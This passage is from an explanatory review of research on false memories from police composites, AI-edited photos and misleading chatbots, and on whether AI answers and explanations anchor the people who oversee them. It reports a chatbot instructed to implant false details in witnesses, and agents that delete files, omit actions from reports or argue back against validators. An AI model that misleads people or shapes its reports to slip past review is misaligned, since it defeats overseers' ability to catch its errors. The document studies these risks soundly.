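Sporer and colleagues add two conditions: the witness saw the culprit only briefly, and saw the composite shortly before the lineup. The reasoning is that a witness with a strong, fresh memory will notice that the composite is wrong and disregard it. A few days later, the composite may be easier to recall than the culprit. The experiments by Davies and Jenkins fit this reasoning, since the harm was smaller when witnesses saw the culprit for longer, or when they answered a questionnaire about his features before seeing the composite,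 though the questionnaire could backfire if their answers were wrong.

The claim about the timing of the composite has weaker support. Viewers in the 2005 experiment had a long look at the face and saw the composite two days before the lineup. Under these conditions the composite should not have harmed their accuracy, but they made far fewer correct picks, mostly because they declined to pick anyone. The conditions may therefore predict when people will pick the wrong person, but not when they will lose confidence in their own memory.

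It is also unclear how often real cases meet these conditions. Witnesses to street crimes often see the culprit only briefly, and they may look up the published composite again just before a lineup. No viewing experiment has tested the effect of repeated exposure.

### Police guidance and the courts

Some police guidance presented the harm from making composites as established before the evidence justified it. Wisconsin law requires police agencies to adopt written policies on eyewitness identification, and the attorney general's office offers them best practices, according to the Innocence Project's *Eyewitness Identification Reform in Wisconsin*. The 2009 edition of the Wisconsin Department of Justice's *Model Policy and Procedure for Eyewitness Identification* warned that making a composite "can damage an eyewitness's ability to identify the true perpetrator" later, as Tredoux and colleagues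 report. The word "can" makes the warning hard to call false, but only one article had clearly found such damage.

Vredeveldt and Tredoux quote a 2009 law article that went further, stating that the composite either replaces the original face in the witness's memory or blends with it. In their 2022 review, they concluded that the research still could not support firm recommendations about composites and later identifications. That applies to advice that composites are safe as well as to advice that they are dangerous.

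*Eyewitness Identification* (2013, updated March 2025), from the small police department in Fennimore, Wisconsin, does not repeat the warning that building a composite might damage memory. It warns instead that outside information can contaminate the composite, for instance if the person making it already knows something about the case. It therefore recommends that, where practical, neither that person nor the witness have such information.

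The New Jersey Supreme Court took a more careful position than the one in Wisconsin's policy. In *State v. Henderson* (2011, text on FindLaw), the court reviewed decades of research on eyewitnesses and accepted that composites tend to be poor likenesses. In one study it cited, students used software to make composites of people from their old high schools, and others from the same schools could name only 3 of the 500 people depicted.

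The court contrasted Wells and colleagues' finding that building a composite harms memory with Mauldin and Laughery's finding that it helps. It also noted that Wells and colleagues had called the research sparse and inconsistent, and had not argued that police should use composites much less often. The court declined to make a finding about the effect on memory and placed no limits on the use of composites.

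The court did find that other witnesses can distort a person's memory and inflate their confidence. Its evidence included a 1980 experiment by Loftus and Greene, in which people read another witness's account of someone they had seen. When the account mentioned a moustache that the person didn't have, 69% later "recognised" a man with a moustache, compared with 13% of the control group. The court ordered the police to ask witnesses whether they had discussed the identification with anyone and what was said.

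## AI-made images and conversations as sources of false memory

Composites from older police software rarely look like photographs of real people, which may limit the harm they do. Generative AI can make pictures that look like photographs and can question a witness in fluent conversation. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab, working with Elizabeth Loftus, tested whether such pictures and conversations can create false memories.

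### Edited photographs

In *Synthetic Human Memories*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024) gave 200 Americans two minutes to look through 24 photographs, including news pictures, holiday views and an astronaut's portrait. The participants played Pac-Man for two minutes, then saw the 24 scenes again in one of four versions. A control group saw the original photographs and a second group saw edited ones. A third group saw five-second videos that an AI tool had made from the originals, and a fourth saw videos it had made from the edited photographs.

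The researchers had used Photoshop's AI features to edit 12 of the 24 pictures. For example, they added a military vehicle to one scene and changed a runner's ethnicity in another. They then showed each picture with one detail masked and asked about that detail in the original photograph. People could agree, disagree or say they were unsure, and they rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The table covers the 12 pictures that had edited versions.

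| What people saw second | False memories | Ratio to control | Correct memories | Confidence in false memories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs (control) | 18.9% | 1 | 66.2% | 4.5 |
| AI videos of the originals | 23.7% | 1.25 | 58.2% | 4.4 |
| AI-edited photographs | 31.4% | 1.67 | 53.9% | 5.0 |
| AI videos of the edited photographs | 38.7% | 2.05 | 43.8% | 5.4 |

Both groups that saw edited content had significantly more false memories than the control group. Only the group that saw videos of edited pictures was also significantly more confident in its false memories, by a factor of 1.19.

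Among people who saw videos of edited pictures, the share of correct answers was 22 percentage points lower than in the control group, and the share of false answers was 20 points higher. Greater caution can't explain these results, because the share of "unsure" answers hardly changed. The four groups did about equally well on the 12 unedited pictures, so the harm was specific to the altered details.

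It is less clear whether the edits changed what people remembered. People saw each photograph for about five seconds, and someone who never noticed whether a bride was smiling may have answered from the second picture. The test also took place in the same session, so it didn't measure whether the false memories lasted.

Every group, including the control group, saw the label "AI-enhanced image" on the second set. The label didn't prevent false memories, but without an unlabelled group we can't tell whether it reduced them. It was also a weak warning, because "enhanced" suggests improved colours more than the removal of a soldier. People who were sceptical of the media, or familiar with AI filters, were not significantly better or worse at resisting the edits.

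### Chatbots that question witnesses

*Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment from the same group. In it, 200 people watched a silent security video of an armed robbery. Three-quarters of them then answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which contained a false detail. One was about a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot.

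Some people answered the questions in a written survey, and others in a chat with what the researchers called an AI police chatbot. One version of the chatbot only asked the questions, while the other also used GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, to comment on each answer. The control group answered no questions at this stage. Everyone then took a memory test, and nearly all took it again a week later. The table gives the share of the five false details that people remembered as real.

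| How people answered the questions | Same day | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| No questions (control) | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Chatbot that only asked | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that also commented | 36.4% | 36.8% |

People who talked to the commenting chatbot had more than three times as many false memories as the control group on the first day, but fewer than twice as many a week later. Their number stayed almost the same, while the control group's nearly doubled. The first memory test may have caused part of that rise, because the control group also answered questions about the false details. After a week, the chatbot users were still more confident in their false memories than the control group was.

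The chatbot misled people because the researchers had instructed it to. When someone accepted a false detail, it called the answer consistent with the evidence and often elaborated on it. When someone resisted, it disputed their answer. After one participant said they were not sure that any robber had a tattoo, the chatbot replied that this did not match the records and that a tattoo would have been easy to miss. The participant later reported having seen one. The experiment shows that a chatbot instructed to mislead can distort a witness's memory, but it does not measure how often an ordinary chatbot would introduce a false detail by itself.

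The group's next experiment used subtler errors, and one of its conditions is closer to an overseer's work. In *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) had 180 people read an article. Some then read an honest or misleading summary of it, others discussed it with an honest or misleading chatbot, and the rest did neither. The misleading summary increased false memories, and the misleading chatbot increased them significantly more. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* reports that people also became less confident about what they remembered correctly. It also notes that the study tested only immediate recall and drew all its information from one article, whereas people usually have several sources to compare.

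An overseer who reads a log, then the AI's summary of it, and then judges from memory is in much the same position as the people who read the misleading summary.

### Whether AI makes false details more harmful

These experiments show that false details harm memory and that AI can supply them easily. They do not test whether a false detail does more harm because an AI made it, since nobody in the photograph experiment saw pictures edited by hand, and nobody in the robbery experiment talked to a human interviewer who gave the same misleading feedback.

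Older research suggests that people can distort memory to a comparable degree without AI. Pataranutaporn and colleagues cite an experiment in which half the participants formed complete or partial false memories after seeing a fake childhood photograph and doing guided imagery exercises over three interviews. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that confirming feedback makes interviewed witnesses more likely to remember invented events.

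One comparison in the robbery experiment comes close to isolating the effect of an AI interviewer. The survey and the simpler chatbot asked the same questions, but only the chatbot's users thought they were talking to an AI. Their results (21.6% for the survey and 26.8% for the chatbot) did not differ significantly. The commenting chatbot did significantly more harm than either, which suggests that its feedback mattered more than the belief that an AI was asking.

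The evidence on realism is mixed. Turning the original photographs into videos did not significantly increase false memories, even though the tool had to invent all the movement. Turning the edited photographs into videos significantly reduced correct memories, but the researchers do not list the rise in false ones, from 31.4% to 38.7%, as significant. A video may also hold attention longer than a still picture, so even a clear difference would not have shown that realism was the cause.

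Convincing false details certainly take less effort to create than they used to. Phone cameras now remove objects and combine several shots into one picture, sometimes without the owner noticing. A chatbot can tailor its replies to thousands of witnesses at once.

### Photorealistic police sketches

Police in Goodyear, a suburb of Phoenix, Arizona, have published two AI-made pictures of suspects. The first, in April 2025, showed a man accused of grabbing a young woman, who escaped. The second, in November, showed a man wanted over a shooting. A police spokesperson told Phoenix New Times (2025) that the department's artist, Officer Mike Bonasera, still interviews the witness and draws the face by hand. He then uses tools such as ChatGPT to make the drawing look like a photograph.

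The department's main reason is publicity. Bonasera says most people ignore a pencil drawing, as Wilkins reports in *Police Admit They're Using ChatGPT to Generate "Sketches" of Suspects*. The AI version drew so much more response that it was "overwhelming for our detectives", Bonasera said in an interview quoted in Police1's *Ariz. PD uses AI to enhance suspect sketches*. When Gizmodo's *Arizona Cops Are Now Using AI-Generated 'Mugshots' to Sketch Crime Suspects* covered the cases, both were still open and neither picture had led to an arrest.

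Critics worry that a photorealistic picture makes the police seem surer of the suspect's appearance than they are, a concern Bonasera has acknowledged. A pencil drawing leaves out many details, and its roughness reminds people that it is a guess. To make the drawing look like a photograph, the AI has to add skin texture, lighting and individual hairs that no witness described.

The November picture carried a disclaimer that it was AI-generated from victim and witness statements and "does not depict a real person", according to PetaPixel's *Arizona Police Department Start Releasing AI-Generated Image of Suspects* (2025). This is clearer than the "AI-enhanced" label in the MIT experiment, but it doesn't identify which features to distrust, and anyone who reposts the picture can crop the disclaimer out.

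The extra attention could cause harm even if realism has no effect on memory, because more people may report an innocent lookalike and more witnesses will see the picture before a lineup.

Searches of PubMed and arXiv turned up no experiment that showed witnesses an AI-made composite and then tested them with a lineup. Such an experiment could show some witnesses an artist's pencil drawing and others a photorealistic AI version of the same drawing, then test both groups using lineups with and without the culprit. Any difference between the groups would come from what the AI added. The nearest evidence is the Open University's comparison of realistic and cruder composites, which tested only the people who had built them.

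The experiment is becoming more urgent because researchers are developing dedicated systems. *IdentiFace* (2026) describes an AI system that generates suspects' faces from written descriptions, simple sketches and blurred surveillance images. Its description template covers eight aspects of a person's appearance, including the size and contour of the ears. Few witnesses will have noticed all of these details, but the system has to draw ears even if the witness doesn't remember them.

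### Sharpened and unmasked photographs

When an AI tool sharpens a blurred photograph of a suspect, it fills in detail that the camera never captured, so the image becomes partly a reconstruction. *AI-Powered Facial Mask Removal Is Not Suitable For Identification* (Cooper and Farid, 2026) describes two cases in which such reconstructions misled members of the public.

After the assassination of the American activist Charlie Kirk in 2025, an AI-"enhanced" version of a grainy surveillance photograph spread online. The AI had invented almost all of the facial features. When the police arrested a suspect, some people doubted that they had the right man because his mugshot didn't match the picture. In January 2026, after a masked immigration agent shot and killed a civilian in Minnesota, internet users had the chatbot Grok remove the mask from a photograph of the agent. A reverse image search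 on that face led people to name Steve Grove, the publisher of the Minnesota Star Tribune, who had nothing to do with the shooting.

In the first case an invented face counted against the real suspect, and in the second it pointed to an innocent man. The people who made these mistakes had probably never seen the person in question, so neither mistake required a false memory. They treated the AI's picture as evidence and judged real faces by their resemblance to it.

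To test how far such pictures can be trusted, Cooper and Farid had ChatGPT and Google's Gemini remove the face masks from photographs of 91 US senators, then used face-recognition software to compare the results with the senators' official portraits. On the software's similarity scale of −1 to 1, two real photographs of the same person scored 0.71 on average, and photographs of different people scored 0.04. The AI-made faces scored about 0.4, so they carried some information about the real face but far less than a real photograph would.

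Police who use such software have to decide how similar two faces must be to count as a match. At a setting that would wrongly match one pair of strangers in 100, the software failed to match 6% to 8% of the unmasked senators with their own portraits. At a stricter setting of one pair in a million, it failed for 45% to 52% of them. With pairs of real photographs, it failed less than 0.01% of the time even at the stricter setting. When ChatGPT unmasked the same senator 100 times, the similarity scores ranged from 0.29 to 0.54.

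The AI models' training data may have included many photographs of these senators, so the models could do worse with a stranger. The study also tested software, so it didn't measure how often a person would be fooled or whether seeing an unmasked face would change what a witness remembers.

In September 2026, the sheriff's office in Martin County, North Carolina, took down an AI-altered picture it had posted to identify people connected to a break-in at a speedway. Sheriff Drew Robinson said the office would no longer use AI to enhance photographs of suspects (Weston, 2026, *Martin County Sheriff's Office will no longer use artificial intelligence*).

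### AI-made faces in lineups

Researchers have tested AI-made faces in lineups, but as fillers, which are not reconstructions of anyone and which the witness doesn't see beforehand. The worry is that the suspect's photograph will stand out as the only real one. The practical advantages are that the supply is unlimited and no real person's face has to be used as a filler.

Bell, Menne and colleagues (2024) ran the largest of these studies, *On the advantages of using AI-generated images of filler faces*. They showed 766 people a staged video in which four football fans beat up a rival supporter. Each person then saw four lineups of six faces, two with a culprit and two with an innocent suspect instead. The other faces in each lineup, called fillers, were either photographs from a research database or faces that Photoshop's AI generated from a short description of the culprit.

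When the six faces appeared together, people picked the innocent suspect in about 5% of the lineups with AI-made fillers and 10% of those with photographs. When the faces appeared one at a time, the figures were 10% and 14%. The type of filler did not significantly affect people's ability to detect the culprit.

Bell and colleagues conclude that the lineups with AI-made fillers were perfectly fair, because their statistical model found no tendency to pick the suspect for standing out. But the model can't detect a tendency to pick the suspect less often than the fillers, and their counts suggest there may have been one. In the lineups without a culprit, people who saw AI-made fillers picked a face 454 times. If all six faces had been equally tempting, about 76 of those picks would have been of the innocent suspect, but only 59 were. A gap this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time,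 or somewhat more often given that each person saw two such lineups. If the gap is real, the AI-made faces may have fitted the description better than the real suspects did, which would make witnesses less likely to pick guilty suspects as well as innocent ones.

The pictures were also only 142 by 214 pixels, and the researchers had thrown out any with obvious flaws. Witnesses might notice more in a full-size image. But if carefully chosen AI faces pass for photographs, composites made with the same technology will lack the artificial look of older composites.

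Two other studies are encouraging but provide less evidence about innocent suspects. Dörsch, Nichols and colleagues (2026), in *Towards synthetic fillers for fair photo lineups*, made fillers by altering a suspect's own photograph, keeping age, sex and ethnicity roughly constant. Their 452 participants picked the right person from eight faces about 70% of the time. The researchers take this to mean that the suspect neither stood out nor disappeared among the fillers. But every lineup contained the right person, and no group saw real fillers for comparison. Accuracy among people who weren't biometrics experts ranged from 53% for the lineup of Asian men to 83% for the lineup of Black men. A University of Latvia study of 206 people, *Aculiecinieka precizitāte mākslīgā intelekta un cilvēka veidota personas uzrādīšanā atpazīšanai*, found no significant difference in accuracy between lineups made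 by AI and by people.

In a larger project at East Texas A&M University, the psychologist Curt Carlson has a $100,000 grant to compare real and AI-made lineup fillers. Carlson is concerned that a real suspect might stand out among five generated faces, or that the generated faces might resemble a guilty suspect too closely for a witness to tell them apart. According to the university's *Can AI Make Police Lineups Fairer?*, the team will run online experiments with thousands of people. It will also use eye-tracking glasses to record which faces witnesses look at, for how long, and whether they concentrate on the eyes and nose or on the hair. The university announced the project in September 2026, and the team has not yet reported results.

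## The case that AI answers and explanations anchor the people who check them

Unlike an eyewitness, an overseer can usually go back to the evidence, but people who worry about anchoring argue that this isn't enough to prevent an AI's account from doing harm. In the strongest form of their view, an overseer who knows what the AI concluded no longer judges the evidence afresh.

An overseer who has read the AI's answer only has to check whether the evidence fits it, which is easier than working out what the evidence shows with no answer in mind. A capable AI's wrong answers will usually fit most of the evidence, because an answer that clashed with obvious facts would fool nobody. The overseer therefore finds mostly evidence that agrees with the answer and becomes more confident in it. Checking for longer doesn't help if it only turns up more evidence that fits.

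If this is right, human review adds less safety than it appears to. A company that records an AI's conclusion and a reviewer's approval may be counting the AI's judgment twice.

People often have good reason to move towards an AI's answer, so the most revealing test of anchoring is whether they lose confidence in wrong answers as they examine the evidence.

### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

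Recchia and colleagues measured this in their main experiment. They hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who worked through 48 questions over several weeks. The questions each had two possible answers and covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery, and translation of Lojban, an invented language. The researchers had written or reworded them so that nobody could find the answers by pasting the text into a search engine.

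The freelancers gave three judgments on each question:

1. They used a slider to show how probable they thought each answer was.
2. They read GPT-4's answer and its argument, then gave a revised probability. They knew that its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".
3. They researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI chatbots, and gave a final probability.

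About half of them also received research guidance at the second step. GPT-4 wrote this list of six questions, which were meant to help them check whether its argument was sound.

GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions. The freelancers knew very little about the subjects at first, and gave the right answer an average probability of about 53% (converted from the researchers' log-odds scale), barely better than chance. By the end, the average was 79% in the group without guidance and 76% in the group with it. Overall, GPT-4's answers and the research left people much better informed.

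On the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, however, people became more confident in its answer when they read it, and more confident again after they had researched it. The first increase is reasonable, since they had good grounds to think that any given answer was probably right. The second is harder to defend, as Bayes' rule shows. If *E* is whatever the research turned up, then

log odds after = log odds before + log [ *P*(*E* if the answer is right) / *P*(*E* if the answer is wrong) ]

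When the answer is wrong, the last term averages zero or less for anyone who judges both probabilities correctly. They will sometimes find misleading evidence, but over many questions their confidence in wrong answers should fall or stay level. The freelancers' confidence rose, so they probably searched in a lopsided way or gave too much weight to what they found.

A more charitable explanation is that public sources may also mislead on the questions GPT-4 got wrong, since it learned from a great deal of public text. Someone who found a web page that agreed with GPT-4 may not have realised that the two could share a mistake. With only 12 wrong answers, a few such questions could have strongly affected the average.

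The freelancers' comments suggest that many took a lack of contradiction as confirmation. One found nothing that specifically disputed GPT-4's wrong answer and concluded that it must be right. Another worked through the suggested questions to see whether the results matched GPT-4's answer, which was also wrong, and found that they did. Failing to find a contradiction is good evidence only if the search would probably have found one if the answer were wrong, and 20 minutes of reading about surgery may not be enough for a layperson to do so.

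A third freelancer also became more confident in a wrong answer, but for a better reason. They knew they could not follow the legal material well enough to decide, and leaned towards GPT-4 because it was usually right. However, GPT-4's general record was no reason to become more confident than before the research.

### Guidance from the system under review

The research guidance did not help. People who received it got 73% of the questions right, while people who did not got 74% right, a difference small enough to be chance. The researchers ran the experiment in two waves. The guidance group did significantly worse in the first (72% compared with 74%) and slightly, but not significantly, better in the second (75% compared with 74%). The researchers had not planned to analyse the waves separately, so the first result is weak evidence of harm.

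A more worrying result is that guidance reduced how far people moved towards GPT-4's right answers, but not how far they moved towards its wrong ones.

Part of the problem was poor guidance. Experts reviewed the suggestions for the 12 questions that GPT-4 had got wrong. They judged that only 39% of the suggestions, and 55% of those GPT-4 had marked as high priority, were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Each question had at least one such suggestion. Many suggestions would also have taken a long time to research properly. Recchia and colleagues suggest that the extra work may have led people to follow the list mechanically instead of thinking critically about the answer.

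Unsurprisingly, a model that had missed a problem gave poor guidance on where to find it. An overseer who asks an AI system which parts of its work to check faces the same difficulty, though a newer model might write better guidance.

### What the experiment leaves open

One result counts against the strongest form of the anchoring view. The odds that people gave to GPT-4's answer grew by about twice as large a factor when the answer was right as when it was wrong. They were therefore still using what they learned from their research to judge the answers, but not well enough to turn against the wrong ones on average.

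The freelancers each did about 16 hours of research, yet they scored no higher than the 75% they would have got by accepting all of GPT-4's answers without checking.

The experiment can't show how much of this was due to anchoring, because everyone saw GPT-4's answer before starting their research. The questions may have been too hard for laypeople to settle in 20 minutes. If a comparison group had done the same research without seeing the answer and rejected the wrong answers more often, that would have shown that seeing GPT-4's answer was part of the problem.

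The study also used an old model, a version of GPT-4 from June 2023. A current model would probably get many more of these questions right. Accepting its answers would then be a better strategy, but its remaining errors would probably be harder to find. People who had seen hundreds of correct answers might also check less carefully.

Experts might do better than the freelancers did. Zewe (2026), in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, describes research in which non-experts deferred to an AI system for diagnosing skin cancer even when it was wrong, while clinicians were more likely to catch its errors. Recchia and colleagues also caution that the bias may be weaker where answers are easier to evaluate. But they used laypeople partly because overseers will increasingly have to judge systems that know more than they do. Clinicians can recognise a bad diagnosis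 partly because they already understand the disease, and there may be no equivalent expert for some of the work AI systems now produce.

### Recommendations that come with reasons

An AI system that explains its conclusion might be easier to oversee than one that gives only a verdict, because the overseer can check the reasons against the evidence. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on real applications to MIT Solve, which runs entrepreneurship competitions for projects with a social purpose.

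In their field experiment, 228 evaluators screened 48 early-stage proposals and made 3,002 decisions, about 13 each, on whether a proposal should go forward. They worked under three conditions: without AI, with an AI recommendation to pass or reject the proposal, and with both the recommendation and a written rationale. The researchers call the rationale a narrative rather than an explanation of the AI's decision because it gives reasons for the recommendation but may not describe how the system arrived at it.

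Evaluators who had AI help were 19% more likely to agree with the AI's recommendation, and its influence was strongest when it recommended rejection. Narratives increased compliance further. Evaluators were more likely to follow a narrative if it was persuasive or if its assessments of the different criteria were consistent with each other.

Readers naturally look for consistency, but it is weaker evidence in an AI's narrative than among independent witnesses, because the parts of the narrative are not independent. If the system misunderstands a proposal at the start, it may repeat the mistake under every criterion, which will look like several reasons for rejection. Fluent writers, human or AI, also tend to remove the unexplained details that might have alerted a reader to the mistake.

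Lane and colleagues report that both groups with AI help still made better decisions than evaluators without it. Evaluators followed the AI's recommendations more often when these came with narratives, but their decisions were no better than with bare recommendations. The extra compliance must therefore have done roughly as much harm as good. There were also signs that narratives led evaluators to reject more of the unconventional proposals with high potential.

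Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes the researchers as finding that bare recommendations improved decision quality "whereas narrative explanations do not". This conflicts with the 2025 finding that both forms of help were better than none. In both accounts, though, adding a narrative to a recommendation made people more compliant without improving their decisions.

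### Proposals that the AI should not have rejected

The harm is easiest to see in the good proposals that the AI wrongly recommended rejecting, which the researchers identified by having experts rate all the proposals separately. Evaluators who saw only the AI's recommendation to reject these proposals overruled it 80% of the time, while those who also saw a narrative overruled it 40% of the time. Charles Ayoubi, one of the researchers, gave these figures in ESSEC Knowledge's podcast *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox*.

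Evaluators wrongly rejected proposals about 20% of the time when the AI gave no reasons and about 60% of the time when it did, though they could read the whole proposal in both cases. According to Wright, the researchers concluded that evaluators had relied on the AI's persuasive text instead of checking the proposals themselves.

This is the most direct evidence that an AI's narrative can weaken oversight, because the two groups differed only in whether they saw the narrative. But Ayoubi's figures cover only cases where the AI was wrong to recommend rejection. Where it was right, the same deference would have prevented mistakes, which is probably why the narratives did not lower the average quality of decisions in the 2025 results. Ayoubi also doesn't say how often evaluators without AI passed these proposals, so we know that the narrative made people worse at catching this kind of error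 than a bare recommendation did, but not whether they did worse than they would have with no AI.

How much the extra rejections matter depends on what the review is for. The organizers of a competition with limited money may accept rejecting some good proposals if they also reject many bad ones. A safety reviewer is usually looking for the few cases where the AI is wrong, so a narrative that halves how often people overrule those errors defeats the purpose of the review.

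The standard for a good proposal was also a matter of opinion. The experts' ratings were separate from the evaluators' decisions, but nobody can yet know which projects would have succeeded. A well-written case against a proposal can sway the reader more easily when the proposal's quality is uncertain than when the answer can be checked.

### When explanations help people check

Persuasive explanations do not always change how well people decide. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) describes a large experiment in which people did classification tasks with an AI system's prediction, either alone or with a narrative explanation. The narratives varied in persuasiveness, but none made a meaningful difference to people's accuracy compared with the prediction alone.

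Further analysis suggested that more persuasive narratives may have slowed people down and made them worse at telling the AI's correct predictions from its incorrect ones. This would support the anchoring view, since an overseer's main task is to tell the two apart. But the analysis was exploratory, so it justifies another experiment but doesn't establish the effect.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) provides the best counterevidence. People answered questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools, with help from a model that got 60% of them right. Some saw only the model's prediction, while others also saw its estimated probabilities, an expert's explanation or an explanation written by a large language model (LLM).

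| What people saw | Agreed when the model was right | Recovered when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Predicted probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| LLM explanation | about 88–97% | 36–50% | 72.5% |

The ranges in the last row follow from the other results. People with LLM explanations recovered from more of the model's errors than any other group did, but still from fewer than half of them. To reach 72.5% overall, they must have agreed with at least 87.5% of its correct predictions.

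People who read the explanations accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones, and they were the only group to do better than the model alone. If explanations only anchored people, these readers would have accepted more wrong answers as well as more right ones.

The task may explain the difference from the other experiments. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can follow an explanation step by step and notice where it fails. The freelancers in the experiment by Recchia and colleagues had to find outside facts about surgery or law, and MIT Solve's evaluators had to judge a project's promise. An explanation is probably less useful and more dangerous when an overseer can't test each step and can judge only whether it sounds right.

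This result also needs some caution, because the published statistics imply that only about 80 people took part across the four groups. People given LLM explanations rated them highly for clarity (4.40) and trust (4.45), yet they still missed more than half of the model's errors.

### How close the tasks are to overseeing an AI

The experiment by Recchia and colleagues deserves the most weight as a test of oversight because people were judging the AI's own answer, knew it was sometimes wrong and could look for evidence elsewhere. Its main weakness is the missing comparison group. The screening experiment has a better comparison and took place in a real organisation, but its evaluators were judging proposals and could ignore the AI's advice, whereas an overseer has to decide whether the AI's work is acceptable.

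The LSAT and classification experiments are less like oversight. In them, people chose answers to short, self-contained problems with an AI's help. The experiments help show what an explanation adds to a prediction, but they are less informative about how someone would check a long piece of work.

None of these four experiments asked people to review code or a record of an AI agent's actions. Chen and colleagues used material closer to this, with five AI models as the overseers. Elaborate accounts led some of the models to reject more correct work. Across 4,551 judgments on 19 compliance tasks, the models caught nearly all the errors however elaborate the account was. When the researchers removed the labels linking each piece of evidence to an option, about 60% of the rejections of correct work included a complaint that it was unclear which option the evidence belonged to.

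Extra rejections are the opposite of what the anchoring view predicts, but we can infer little about people from them, because the models were always shown the evidence that exposed each error. A person reviewing an agent's log may have to find one revealing line among thousands, and may stop looking after reading a plausible account of what the agent did.

Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where researchers oversaw real agents. It distinguishes between setting an agent's task and permissions beforehand, watching it work, and checking its work afterwards. Agents can act quickly across many systems, and when their actions drift from the user's goal, they may alter data or delete files before anyone notices. A person who checks the work afterwards has to reconstruct what happened.

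The fieldwork shows why an agent's report could be so influential, though it did not measure anchoring. A reviewer has to reconstruct what happened, and the report provides a ready-made account. That account may also leave out most of what the agent did, as Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found.

Asking the agent for more detail may not solve this. The D^3 Institute at Harvard describes research in which professionals tried to validate a model's output, and the model sometimes pushed back and tried to persuade them. The experiments on fixed answers and written narratives did not include this kind of exchange, in which an overseer's doubts can prompt the system to give new arguments for the conclusion under review.

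## The case that relying on AI help is usually reasonable

People who defend reliance on AI point out that an AI's answer is itself evidence. If a system is usually right, an answer is more likely to be true once the system has given it, and an overseer who ignored this would be throwing information away. Checking also takes time and effort that the overseer could spend on something else. On this view, accepting an AI's answer after a quick look is often sensible, even though some wrong answers will get through.

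Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that researchers should judge a person's strategy for using AI rather than whether the AI happened to be right in a given case. Someone who carries an umbrella because the forecast gave a 90% chance of rain hasn't made a mistake if the day stays dry. Many experiments nonetheless count every acceptance of a wrong AI answer as "overreliance". Some people would have made the same mistake by themselves, so overreliance in this sense doesn't always mean that someone did worse with AI help than without it.

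### How far an answer should move a reviewer

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and a reviewer thinks there is a 40% chance that A is right. An AI system that gets 75% of such questions right then answers A. It is three times as likely to give this answer if A is right (75%) as if A is wrong (25%). If its mistakes are unrelated to the reviewer's, Bayes' rule multiplies the reviewer's odds by three:

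(0.4 / 0.6) × 3 = 2

Odds of 2 to 1 are a probability of 67%, so the reviewer, who leaned towards B before, should now lean towards A. If A turned out to be wrong, an experimenter might record over-reliance, even though the reviewer had reasoned correctly.

By the same rule, a reviewer should overrule this system only if they were more than 75% sure of the other answer beforehand. A reviewer who gave A only a 20% chance, for example, should move to 43% and still choose B. The AI studied by Berger and colleagues was about as accurate as this one, and it seems unlikely that most people who rejected its correct advice were that sure of their own view.

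Now suppose the reviewer looks for material that supports A, and would find some 90% of the time if A is right and 80% of the time if A is wrong. The second figure is high because a capable AI's wrong answers usually have some support. Finding support multiplies the odds that A is right by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, which raises the probability from 67% to only about 69%. Finding none multiplies the odds by 0.1/0.2, or one half, which lowers the probability to 50%.

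A successful search should therefore barely change the reviewer's mind. A reviewer who ends up 80% sure has treated the support as twice as likely to turn up if A is right as if it is wrong, when it is only slightly more likely. Any rise beyond 69% is bias, and this kind of bias could explain why the freelancers Recchia and colleagues hired grew surer of wrong answers after researching them.

The example also shows why a sensible overseer might skip the search. If it succeeds, A is still the better answer, and if it fails, A and B are equally likely. Neither result is a reason to switch to B, so the search can't improve the choice between them, however little effort it takes. The search is useful only if some mistakes are worse than others. An overseer who wanted to be at least 60% sure before approving an answer would approve A at 67% but reject it at 50%, so a failed search would change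 the decision.

### Mazes and the cost of checking

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) turned this reasoning into a theory of behavior. They proposed that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit of getting it right, and accept the answer unchecked when checking isn't worth the effort. They tested the theory in five experiments with 731 people in total.

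The participants saw a maze with four exits and had to pick the one that led out. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people in pilot studies who worked alone. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

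In the first experiment, the highlighted route made no clear difference in small and medium mazes, but it made people accept fewer wrong suggestions in large ones. The theory predicts this because a small maze takes about as long to solve as to check, while tracing a route through a large maze is much easier than finding one.

The second experiment gave people the same route as a list of written directions ("left, left, up, right"), which they had to follow with a finger or by eye. They accepted more wrong suggestions than people who saw the highlighted route, and about as many as people who saw no explanation. In the third experiment, the route turned blue wherever it continued past a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, though only 15 people saw this version. The fourth experiment paid a bonus for each correct maze, and people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was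 50 cents than when it was 1 cent. In the last experiment, people gave up more pay to have the highlighted route in medium mazes than in small ones. They also gave up more for the highlighted route than for written directions.

These results are hard to reconcile with the strongest form of the anchoring view, which holds that seeing an answer is enough to stop people from judging the evidence afresh. If that were true, a change of colour or a bonus of 50 cents shouldn't have made much difference. But the experiments don't show that people checked as much as they should have, because a person can check more when it takes less effort and still check too little.

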